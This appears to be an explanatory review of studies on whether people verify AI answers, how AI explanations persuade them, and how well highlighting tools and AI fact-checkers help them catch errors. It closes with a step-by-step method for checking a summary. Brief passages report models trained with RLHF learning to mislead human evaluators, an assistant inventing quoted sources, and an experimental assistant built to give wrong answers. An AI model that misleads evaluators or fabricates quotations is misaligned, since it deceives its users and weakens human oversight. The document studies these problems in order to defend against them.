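Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) apply similar reasoning to explanations. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. They also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation, though checking a route through a maze is an exception.

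An explanation of where the capercaillie study took place could quote the sentence about the Cairngorms, which a reader with the article could find in seconds. An explanation of the main finding could cite the paragraphs about artificial nests and real hens, which would save some searching. But the reader would still have to read the whole article to be sure that this was the main finding, while accepting the answer would take no more effort than it would without an explanation.

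### Do people check when they can?

An experiment in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana et al., 2026) shows how often people skip a check that would take a few minutes. The 917 participants each answered nine questions, in three rounds, about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. In each round, they could watch three videos that contained the answers. Some also had an AI assistant that had processed the videos. For part of this group, the assistant gave plausible but wrong answers in the last round, without warning.

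With a deceptive AI assistant, people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video got only about 20% of the answers right, compared with about half without an AI. Among people who had watched that part, the assistant lowered accuracy by only 9 percentage points for short videos and 5 for long ones. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 with or without an AI, and was only slightly lower for people who hadn't watched.

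In the deceptive round, people skipped the relevant part of the video for 45% of the questions when the videos were under a minute long, and for 60% when they lasted one to five minutes. Møller and colleagues assigned the lengths at random, so this is good evidence that people check less when checking takes longer. People also watched less and asked the AI more as the rounds went on. A few did become suspicious. With short videos, people asked the AI and then turned to the video for 16% of answers when the assistant was deceptive and 8% when it was helpful. With long videos, the figures were 14% and 10%.

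People who chose to watch may have been more careful in general, so watching may not account for all of their higher accuracy. People had also come to trust the assistant because it had been right for two rounds. And all the questions had simple answers, such as the name of the gallery the thieves broke into. To check a summary, people would have to watch the whole video, so they would presumably skip the check even more often.

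Outside experiments, users question a minority of answers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined two large collections of real chatbot conversations from before November 2025 and found 368,644 cases in which a user replied to an answer that could be checked. The user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these cases and carried on in the rest.

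This figure only approximates how often people check answers, because the records don't show whether they opened a source or searched the web, and the study excluded answers that got no reply. Some of the questions were also weak checks, since asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" relies on the same system that made the claim. An AI model sorted the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those the model had labeled as questioning an answer, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed.

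Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These made up 14% of the conversations about technical help but only 5% of those about writing. The difference may be partly because people can often test technical advice by trying it.

The chatbots seldom made checking easy. About 32% of their answers appeared to invoke research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. Both figures are rough, because the software used to detect appeals to authority was right about two thirds of the time and the saved records had lost some of the links.

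### How much do explanations persuade?

An explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer by making checking seem unnecessary, or by changing the minds of those who do think about the answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 people, who judged 20 claims each. Half of the claims were false. People had written the claims to fool others, and checking each one took at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

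People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Ten passages from Wikipedia raised this to 73%, and an explanation by GPT-3.5 raised it to 74%. The explanations were much faster, at 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 for the passages. But the averages conceal what happened when the AI was wrong, as it was for 22% of the claims:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
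|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

The claims the AI got wrong were hard for everyone, but people with a wrong explanation did worse than those with no help, so the explanation misled some of them. If accuracy in each column stayed the same, people would do better with explanations than with passages whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. Today's models are right far more often than GPT-3.5 was, which raises people's average accuracy but doesn't help them with the answers that are still wrong.

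The CSIRO experiment left open whether people can resist a wrong explanation when they also have the source. The group that saw both passages and explanations helps answer this. They spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages, and most said they relied on them. When the explanation was wrong, they judged the claim correctly 43% of the time. That is less than the 54% for people with passages alone, and not reliably better than the 35% for people with explanations alone. Each group had only 16 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but having the source clearly gives little protection against a wrong explanation.

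People often said they trusted an explanation because it looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, or because they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. When people who had only the explanation rejected a wrong one, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation labeled as false a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then confirmed both places.

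Seeing arguments for both sides made people less likely to believe the wrong side, but also less likely to believe the right one. The AI could argue well for something false. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for games won, with 2,326. In the argument against it, the AI correctly ranked him fifth, but in the argument for it, the AI just repeated that he ranked third. A reader who has only the two arguments can't tell which rank is right.

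The explanations also contained the AI's verdict, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the argument and how much from the verdict itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues separated the two. They asked 308 people eight questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI answered every question and was wrong half the time, though participants didn't know this. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

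| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Much of their agreement with wrong answers therefore reflects what they already believed. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by less than five, though agreement with wrong answers, at 78%, had limited room to rise further. The explanations did persuade some people, but most of those who accepted a wrong answer would probably have accepted it without an explanation.

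The explanations had a clearer effect on how people felt about the answers. For wrong answers without sources, an explanation raised people's confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7. People also thought the explanations justified right and wrong answers equally well, rating them 5.5 out of 7 in both cases.

Sources alone lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. People spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a source (2.1 minutes versus 1.1). When the AI was wrong, 37% of people who opened a source gave the right answer, versus 24% of people who had links but didn't open them. The sources were relevant and mostly accurate, so many people apparently had the evidence on their screen and still got the answer wrong.

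Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes," then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, making Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Some of that gap may come from the particular questions, since only three explanations contradicted themselves.

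Kim and colleagues found these contradictions by comparing every pair of statements in explanations of under 180 words. They warn that people may not notice a contradiction in a long, complex answer. This fits the much older results, in which students caught fewer contradictions when the text had two extra paragraphs.

Training can make the persuasion problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval. After the training, people accepted 65–70% of the models' wrong answers about long passages, up from 41–47%, although the models' answers had become little or no more accurate.

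### Which cause matters most for synthesized answers?

All three problems are probably worse for synthesized answers. The reader has to notice more relations between facts and keep more in memory. Checking takes longer and is less likely to find an error. An explanation can also connect true facts into a convincing argument for a false conclusion, which the reader can't disprove by looking up any one of those facts.

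The CSIRO results don't show which of these matters most. AI explanations raised acceptance much more for synthesized answers than for simple ones. People who saw the explanations couldn't open the article, so they can't have overlooked evidence in it. They may have found the explanations persuasive, or may not have wanted to think hard about a long answer. The AI may also have contradicted a wrong location more often than a wrong main finding, in which case the difference would come from what the explanations contained rather than how people read them.

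A better experiment would change one thing at a time:

| Change | If people overlook conflicts | If checking seems too costly | If explanations persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay much more for each error caught | Small improvement | Large improvement | Small improvement |
| Turn each claim into a direct question | Large improvement | Small improvement | Small improvement |
| Show the AI's verdict without its argument | Little change | Little change | Large improvement |

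Researchers would have to test each change on both simple and synthesized answers of the same length, with the source available, and record which passages people open. That record matters because someone who never opens the passage that reveals an error can't have overlooked the conflict in it. Each existing experiment covers a small part of this plan. Larger rewards reduced over-reliance in the mazes, questions helped readers use what they knew about a text, and removing the argument made a modest difference with short factual answers. None of these experiments used summaries or lists.

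I suspect the main cause differs between simple and synthesized answers. In the video study, which used simple answers, the deceptive assistant misled people mostly when they hadn't watched the relevant part, so getting them to watch it would have prevented many of those errors. The experts in *DeepFact* examined the sources, often for a long time, and still missed errors in complex sentences. For synthesized answers, persuading people to open the source is probably necessary but not enough.

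## What helps people check, and how far can another AI do it for them?

Many readers never open the source, and those who do still miss errors. Tools can help by taking readers straight to the evidence or by pointing out what may be wrong. But a tool can save time and please its users while letting more errors through, as the AI explanations did at CSIRO. The best test of a tool is whether people catch more errors with it, ideally in summaries. Researchers tried all six tools below with people, but only the GenAudit study tested this with summaries. Three other studies used simpler answers, and two did not count the errors people caught.

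### Highlights and links

Some tools use color to connect an answer to the facts behind it. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models repeat each question with its key facts highlighted, then highlight the same facts wherever the answer used them. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to arithmetic problems and questions about short passages. Only some of the students saw the highlights.

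*PAGEGUIDE* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that highlights the evidence on the source web page itself. Clicking a reference in the answer scrolls to that evidence. In the study, 92 students checked facts on crowded pages, such as timetables and maps, and checked the results of tasks that an AI agent had carried out across several pages.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool for checking such agents after they finish. It picks out the pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. One agent had to find an apartment in Detroit but searched in nearby Highland Park. A user could see this on the reopened page and correct the search there. The study had 14 participants.

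| Tool | Time per answer, without and with the tool | Success on wrong answers, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| HoT | 62 s, 47 s | 72%, 55% |
| PageGuide | 73 s, 67 s | 60%, 70% |
| HANSEL | 168 s, 130 s | 61%, 68% |

In the HANSEL study, people succeeded only if they gave the right answer, which is harder than noticing that the agent's answer was wrong. The reported times cover only the tasks that people got right.

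The HoT highlights cut checking time by nearly 25% and helped people correctly judge 84% of right answers, up from 79%, but people caught far fewer wrong ones. At these rates, the highlights would raise people's overall accuracy whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. People probably missed more errors because the highlights show which facts a model used, not whether it used them properly. A calculation can be wrong even if all the numbers in it are correct, just as a summary can be false even if it contains only true facts.

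PageGuide did better, helping people catch more wrong answers. They spent almost the same time on wrong answers with or without the tool (76 and 77 seconds), but their time on right answers fell from 82 to 71 seconds with it. They apparently confirmed right answers faster without rushing past wrong ones. The exact times are somewhat uncertain, because the overall averages are lower than the averages for either kind of task.

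Perhaps the results differed because PageGuide sent people to the original page, while HoT showed them the model's own marked-up copy of the question. The two experiments also used different tasks and models, so this is only a guess.

HANSEL's effect on errors is unclear. People judged 28 wrong answers with each interface and gave the right answer for 19 with HANSEL and 17 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 4.8 out of 7 without HANSEL to 6.1 with it. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were correct.

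None of these answers was a summary of a long text. Highlights can show the support for each sentence of a summary, but they are less likely to reveal a caveat that the summary left out. HANSEL can't open a page that the agent should have visited but didn't.

Links to exact phrases work best for quotations, because simple software can check whether the words match. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 26 creative professionals an AI assistant that quoted from research on climate storytelling. The assistant underlined each quote in green, yellow or red, depending on how well the words matched the source, and a click opened the document at the right place.

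The underlines made people hover over citations about six times as often (21.4 times on average, up from 3.5). People also opened slightly more sources, but that difference was not significant. Their trust in the AI rose from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7.

The researchers examined all 84 yellow and red quotes and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that were invented. But they didn't measure how many bad quotes people caught or kept out of their scripts, and they didn't review the other 1,256 quotes, which had matched well. A green line shows that the words are in the source, but the quote could still be out of context or fail to support the point it accompanies.

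### Showing what an answer leaves out

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tried to reveal omissions as well as unsupported claims. Their tool answers questions about research papers and compares the claims in three stages:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a model reads each paper one paragraph at a time and lists its claims. A similarity search then finds sentences that may support each one.
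2. When a user asks a question, a model writes an answer, and a second step divides the answer into claims.
3. The tool selects the papers' claims that bear on the question, and a model pairs them with claims in the answer that mean the same thing.

Teal cards show the matched claims, and red cards show relevant claims that are in the papers but missing from the answer. A bar shows what share of the relevant claims the answer included. The tool also flags parts of the answer that don't resemble the evidence the tool selected from the papers. For the capercaillie article, a red card might show that the nests were artificial.

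The cards show only what the first stage found. In a test on 50 biomedical abstracts, the method recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked. Because it reads one paragraph at a time, it could miss a point that depends on several paragraphs together. The reader also has to decide which red cards matter.

The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against likely criticism. People used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary chatbot interface with links to source passages for the other. The researchers advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each.

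| Average for each interface | Ordinary | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Questions asked | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Only the falls in trust and usability were statistically significant. People trusted the AI less with PaperTrail but changed its drafts about as much as they did with the ordinary interface. People who trusted the AI more also edited less with the ordinary interface (a correlation of .57), but the correlation was only .06 with PaperTrail.

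Over half the participants mentioned a lack of time. New questions took about 90 seconds to process, and one person called the responses "excruciatingly slow." Another found the interface cluttered on a laptop. One wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more than they otherwise would have. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, some because delays had kept them from engaging with the information.

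The study did not measure how well people detected errors. Nobody counted the errors in the drafts, and the similarity score treats a corrected number like any other changed word. If a draft was mostly sound, leaving it alone was reasonable. PaperTrail may therefore have helped people find errors without changing how much they edited. PaperTrail lowered trust and the colored underlines raised it, but we can't tell whether either change was good or bad without knowing how many errors people caught.

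### Critiques and suggested corrections

A tool can also point out possible flaws to readers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that people had written to be misleading.

*GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that suggests corrections to summaries. For each summary sentence, a model finds the supporting sentences in the source, then removes or replaces anything unsupported. The user sees the doubtful words in red and any replacement in green, and accepts or rejects the change. In one example, a summary lists an actor's films as *Blue Story* (2018) and *The Old Guard* (2020). The source mentions *Blue Story* with the year 2019, so the correction keeps that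 title but removes its year and the other film.

The researchers tested GenAudit on summaries of news articles in which a model had planted errors. They chose the four best checkers from 23 candidates and gave them three minutes per summary. The checkers found 62.2% of the wrong words without the tool and 79.4% with it. This is the clearest evidence here that a tool can help people find errors in answers that combine information.

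The participants probably found many of the planted errors themselves instead of just accepting GenAudit's flags. In a separate test on summaries by eight models, GenAudit flagged only about 40% of the wrong words, though 95% of the words it flagged were wrong. This inference assumes that the planted errors were about as hard to spot as the errors in that test. But the participants were skilled checkers who knew they were looking for errors. They also worked with short articles, and the researchers did not report how often participants marked correct words as wrong.

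False alarms matter because people may believe them, as the freelancers who checked summaries of Reddit stories sometimes did. GenAudit's replacements were also sometimes wrong, and reviewers accepted 78% of them.

### Why reading one chunk at a time fails

Suggestions are useful only if the AI can find the right evidence. Many AI checkers divide a long source into chunks and compare each claim with one chunk at a time, which makes it easier for a model to notice details. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, illustrate the drawback with a company's policy on free trials:

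1. Only the free-trial plan can be extended.
2. Only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity.
3. The trial lasts 14 days.
4. Users who qualify can request one extension of seven days.

An AI correctly answers that verified new users can extend the free trial once, by seven days. Confirming this requires the first, second and fourth sentences of the source. A checker that reads two neighboring sentences at a time never has all three together, so it finds no evidence for the claim. It also finds no evidence for an invented claim that the trial includes priority email support, so it can't tell the correct claim from the invented one.

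Yu and colleagues' solution is a second pass over the whole text. Their checker, RT4CHART, is based on retromorphic testing, which tests software by working back from a program's output to its input. RT4CHART splits an answer into claims and compares each one with overlapping 25-sentence chunks of the text. It then judges every claim again against the whole text. If a chunk seemed to support or contradict the claim, the model gets that chunk as a hint. Otherwise, it searches the text from scratch. The whole answer fails if even one claim is unsupported.

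The researchers tried three versions of the checker on 408 AI answers and summaries, all using GPT-4o mini:

| How the checker read the source | Unfaithful answers caught | Flagged answers that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks only | 65.5% | 85.1% |
| Whole text at once, without splitting the answer into claims | 63.0% | 86.1% |
| Chunks, then the whole text | 71.8% | 84.5% |

On a larger set of 2,675 answers, the second pass raised the share of unfaithful answers caught from 88.1% to 92.0%. But it also wrongly flagged more of the faithful answers, so the score combining both kinds of mistake did not improve.

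The second pass prevents a false alarm in the free-trial example, but in these tests it caught more errors without reducing false alarms. It may have helped mainly by finding text, such as an exception stated elsewhere, that overrode a chunk that had seemed to support a claim.

The choice of model mattered more than the second pass. With GLM-4.7, a stronger model, the same method caught 98% of the unfaithful answers in the smaller set and 99% in the larger one. But about a third of the answers it flagged in the larger set were faithful. The sources in these tests were fairly short, often dozens of sentences, so the results may not apply to a 100-page report.

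### Checking a report against other research

RT4CHART can check whether an answer matches its source, but not whether other research disagrees. DeepFact-Eval, the specialized agent from the later expert audits, is designed for that harder task. It reads the whole report to work out what a claim means, plans several different searches, and summarizes the documents it finds. Because a summary may omit a decisive detail, the agent then asks specific questions about each document. It repeats these steps until it has enough evidence or reaches its limit, then gives a verdict with reasons.

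Huang and colleagues compared the checker with others on the 621 claims from deep research reports. Using GPT-4.1, it was 83.4% accurate. It beat SAFE, which judges individual facts from search snippets, by 27.5 percentage points, and GPT-Researcher, a general research agent they adapted for checking, by 14.3.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Cost per claim |
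|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | About 80% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | About 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | About 77% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89% | About 56% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | About 80% | Not given |

The shares of unsupported claims caught are calculated from the researchers' other figures, which imply that about 61% of the claims were supported. Out of 100 claims, DeepFact-Eval would accept about 54 of the 61 supported ones and 9 of the 39 unsupported ones, and catch the other 30.

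Accuracy again doesn't show the most important differences. GPT-Researcher was more accurate than SAFE, but it approved almost everything. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced the share of unsupported claims caught from about 77% to 56%, although the researchers describe the loss of accuracy from grouping as minor. For a report with 200 claims, checking in groups would cost $42 instead of $232 but let through nearly twice as many unsupported claims.

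### Can AI checkers replace people?

One view is that AI checkers may soon make human checking unnecessary for most answers. Without help, even specialists did poorly on the hidden *DeepFact* claims and took a long time to check each one. DeepFact-Eval scored far higher on the full set, for about a dollar per claim. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because most of the hidden claims were false, unlike most claims in the full set.

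Human labels can also be less reliable than they seem. When two annotators rechecked the 408 answers in the smaller RT4CHART test, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. In another test, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the human labels on a set of scientific claims. The researchers then reviewed only the cases where it disagreed with the labels, and estimated its accuracy at 94.7%. This review could only raise its score, but it does suggest that the AI was right in many of those cases.

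Supporters of AI checking can add that people often don't check at all, so even an imperfect AI check may be much better than none. They can also point out that the models in these tests are weaker than today's.

The opposing view is that people must still judge the checkers, and DeepFact-Eval's own test illustrates why. Two of the three AI agents whose arguments led experts to revise the test's labels were versions of DeepFact-Eval. If either version persuaded the experts of something false, the test would count that mistake as a correct verdict. The experts did resist most wrong arguments, so the effect may be small. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could tune the test to the habits of the agents involved, and they plan for experts to re-audit it after enough changes.

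A checker may also make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the answer. In the earlier example, an answer with 20 claims had about a 33% chance of containing an error. A checker that catches 80% of errors would reduce this to about 8%. If the checker misses half of the errors because it shares the first AI's misunderstandings, and catches 80% of the rest, the chance is still about 21%.

The risk is probably greatest when the same model writes the answers and checks them. PaperTrail, for example, used Gemini both to write answers and to match their claims with the papers. People's mistakes may overlap less with an AI's. In the first *DeepFact* audit, the expert and the AI were both wrong about 16 hidden claims, close to the 15 or so expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. This helps to explain why experts and AI did better together.

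False alarms create work too. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 rejected about 8% of supported claims. At that rate, a summary of 20 supported claims would get 1.6 false alarms on average. If 2% of claims were wrong and the checker caught 80% of them, only about one warning in six would point to a real error. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower for ordinary claims, since *DeepFact* favored important and doubtful ones. A second AI could also review the warnings. When agents audited each other's verdicts in *DeepFact*, the results were always better than the original verdicts.

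Someone also has to find out how often a checker fails. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the claims it approves are wrong, people would need to examine about 300 randomly chosen approved claims and find no errors. That is practical for a company that checks thousands of summaries a day, but not for someone with a single summary.

For claims about what a particular document says, the first view will probably prove right soon. People could then check only a sample and any claims where a mistake would do serious harm. The second view is stronger for omissions, main findings and conclusions drawn from many sources. AI checkers have had particular trouble with omissions and claims that combine evidence. Better models may overcome these weaknesses, but tests on short answers can't show whether they have.

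### Checking a one-page summary of a long report

In this invented example, suppose you have a one-page AI summary of an 80-page report on a trial of free bus travel for teenagers. Reading the whole report might take two hours, while the steps below might take about 40 minutes. No experiment has tested the steps as a sequence, but each one deals with a problem that people or AI checkers had in the studies above.

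1. Read the report's own summary, conclusions and limitations before you study the AI's version, and write down the points you would expect to see. You note that bus use rose, that the trial cost twice its budget and that it lasted one winter. The AI summary doesn't mention the cost.

2. Mark each claim in the AI summary by how much of the report you need to check it. "Teenagers made 18% more bus trips" probably needs one passage. "Free travel reduced car traffic" needs several, because something else could have reduced it. "Poor evening service was the main obstacle" may need the whole report.

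3. For claims that need one passage, search for the number or name and read the full paragraph or table around it. The 18% is on page 23, but it covers only school days, so add that to the summary.

4. Turn claims about causes, comparisons and the order of events into questions, and answer them from the report. For example, what happened to car traffic in areas without free travel? Page 41 says that it fell just as much there, so the report doesn't support the claim that free travel reduced it.

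5. For claims with words like "main," "all" or "never," look for evidence that would prove them wrong. Search for other obstacles under several names, such as "barrier," "complaint" and "shortage." The report discusses a shortage of drivers at equal length and doesn't rank the two problems, so change "the main obstacle" to "one obstacle."

6. Give the summary and the full report to an AI, preferably a different model from the one that wrote the summary. Ask it to check each claim against the whole report and to quote the evidence with page numbers. Then ask it separately to list the report's important facts and look for each one in the summary. Find every quote in the report yourself before you act on a warning, and don't treat a lack of warnings as proof that the summary is right.

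7. Judge the summary by its most serious remaining error, not by how much of it is correct. If you can't settle a claim, narrow it, remove it or mark it as unchecked.

If you have only ten minutes, do the first step and then check the one or two claims that you plan to act on.
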